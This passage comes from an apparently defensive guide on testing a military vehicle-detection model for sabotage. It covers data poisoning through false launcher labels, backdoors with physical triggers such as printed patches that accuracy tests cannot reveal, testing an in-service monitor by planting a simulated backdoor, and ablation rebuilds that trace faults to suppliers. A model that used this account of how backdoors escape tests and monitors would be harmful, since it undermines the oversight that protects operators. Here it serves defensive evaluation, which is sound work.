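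The team should still use part of its review budget for a random sample. An attacker who learns which sites or classes get extra attention can put the false labels elsewhere, and only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. The team can use the rest to check the boxes that the label audit ranks as most suspicious. Many of these may have the same score. In the truck experiment, Dey and Islam found 396 images tied at the top of the simplest audit, which listed them in dataset order. A team that can review only 200 should draw them at random from the tied group.

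### Why a bad label is not proof of sabotage

If honest workers get 5% of labels wrong, a random check of 100 labels has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one bad label even without sabotage. Finding one is therefore very weak evidence of sabotage. If the office had put the chance of a compromised labeler at 5%, this finding would raise it only to 5.03%.

The pattern of errors is more informative. Suppose the team checks 100 known launchers and finds 20 mislabeled. If the true error rate were 5%, a result that bad would occur by chance about once in ten million such checks. The team can rule out chance, but the errors may still have occurred because launchers under nets are harder to identify than other vehicles.

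The team can separate these explanations by giving the same photographs to other trained labelers. If the new labelers make the same mistakes, the images or the instructions are probably at fault. If they don't, the team should look at who made the original errors and when. Errors would be more worrying if they all came from one account, always labeled launchers as trucks and never the reverse, or appeared after a second person had approved the labels. Suppose 60% of compromised firms would produce one of these patterns, compared with 5% of honest ones. Finding one would then raise the probability that the firm is compromised from 5% to about 39%.

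That evidence justifies an investigation but not an accusation. The program has to correct the false launcher labels whatever the motive, so it doesn't need to establish motive first. Motive does affect the next step, because an honest firm needs better instructions, while a saboteur may have altered other labels that the team hasn't checked.

### What late testing cannot recover

The sampling formula also shows why an accuracy test misses a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test images. Let f now be the share of test images that contain the trigger. If f is zero, the chance of seeing the backdoor is zero, however many images the team uses.

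The team can add likely triggers to its tests. Liezenga and colleagues consider a printed patch on a tank or a building more realistic than invisible noise in the images, because strict security protects military cameras. For the vehicle detector, the team might therefore start with painted shapes, patches and unusual arrangements of vehicles. It cannot test every possible trigger, so a clean result makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

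If the program has a monitor to detect strange behavior in service, the test team can test the monitor too. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends making a model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and checking whether the monitor detects the failure. The team could plant a backdoor in a spare copy of the vehicle detector and show it launchers with the trigger. If the monitor raises no alarm, a lack of alarms in service is little reason to think the deployed detector has no backdoor.

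A test team that starts late also can't recreate records that nobody kept. If a labeler has overwritten its original file and deleted old accounts, the team can correct the labels but may never learn who changed them.

### Tracing a fault to a supplier

A black-box test, in which the team sends in images and sees only the results, seldom identifies the responsible supplier because different faults can produce the same error. If the detector classifies a launcher as a truck, the cause could be false labels, a backdoored starting model, altered training code, dummy vehicles in the photographs, or compression.

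To find the cause, the team can rebuild the detector with one thing changed and see whether the fault disappears.

| What the team changes | Likely source if the fault disappears |
|---|---|
| Uses the weights from before compression | Compression or integration |
| Starts from an unrelated pretrained model | The original pretrained model |
| Replaces the launcher and truck labels with independent ones | The labels |
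| Leaves out one supplier's data | That supplier's labels or the images it handled |
| Uses independently written training code | The prime's training code |

A test that leaves out some of the training data needs a control, because removing any images may change how the detector behaves. Suppose a detector mislabels 20% of netted launchers. When it is retrained without the 3,000 images that a subcontractor labeled, the error rate falls to 6%, but it falls only to 19% when the team instead leaves out 3,000 similar images labeled by the main firm's own staff. The fault therefore seems to come from the subcontractor's share of the data. The team should repeat each training run a few times, since chance can move such figures by a point or two.

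Even then, the subcontractor may not be to blame. It may have received most of the netted launchers, along with poor instructions from the prime contractor. Someone could also have altered its labels after delivery, and comparing hashes would reveal this. If two suppliers introduced the same fault, leaving out only one of them may not remove it.

This method works best for faults the team can already reproduce. It won't help with a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, because all the rebuilt detectors will perform equally well on ordinary photographs.

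### Events that reopen the threat model

A test result applies to the detector, suppliers and use that existed on the day of the test. The Department of Defense's cyber testing manual tells programs to reassess risk after changes such as new components, new attack methods, altered supply chains and different missions. The Department of Defense's operational testing manual requires program managers to define in advance what will trigger more testing after a system enters service. For the vehicle detector, the list might look like this:

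| Event | Assumption that may no longer hold | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler adds a subcontractor | The program knows who can edit labels | Ask what the company can change, then sample its labels |
| The model supplier issues an update | The earlier scan applies | Scan the new model before and after fine-tuning, then repeat the launcher tests |
| The program adds or revises a dataset | Error rates are known and test images are separate | Check hashes and overlap with the test set, then sample the labels |
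| The labeler adopts a new tool or instructions | Workers make independent mistakes | Recheck difficult vehicles, such as netted launchers |
| A supplier has a breach or a new owner | The same people control the files | Compare current files with older copies |
| Analysts stop viewing every photograph | Someone will notice a missed launcher | Score the consequences again |

Most of these events call for one or two checks, not a full repeat of the test plan. A model update has wider effects than a new dataset because the prime contractor has to fine-tune and compress the new model, and each step can invalidate an earlier test result.

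The contract should require suppliers to notify the program before a new subcontractor starts work or a new model goes into service, because the program can respond only to changes it knows about. The team should also ask again about subcontractors at fixed intervals, in case a supplier forgets to report one.
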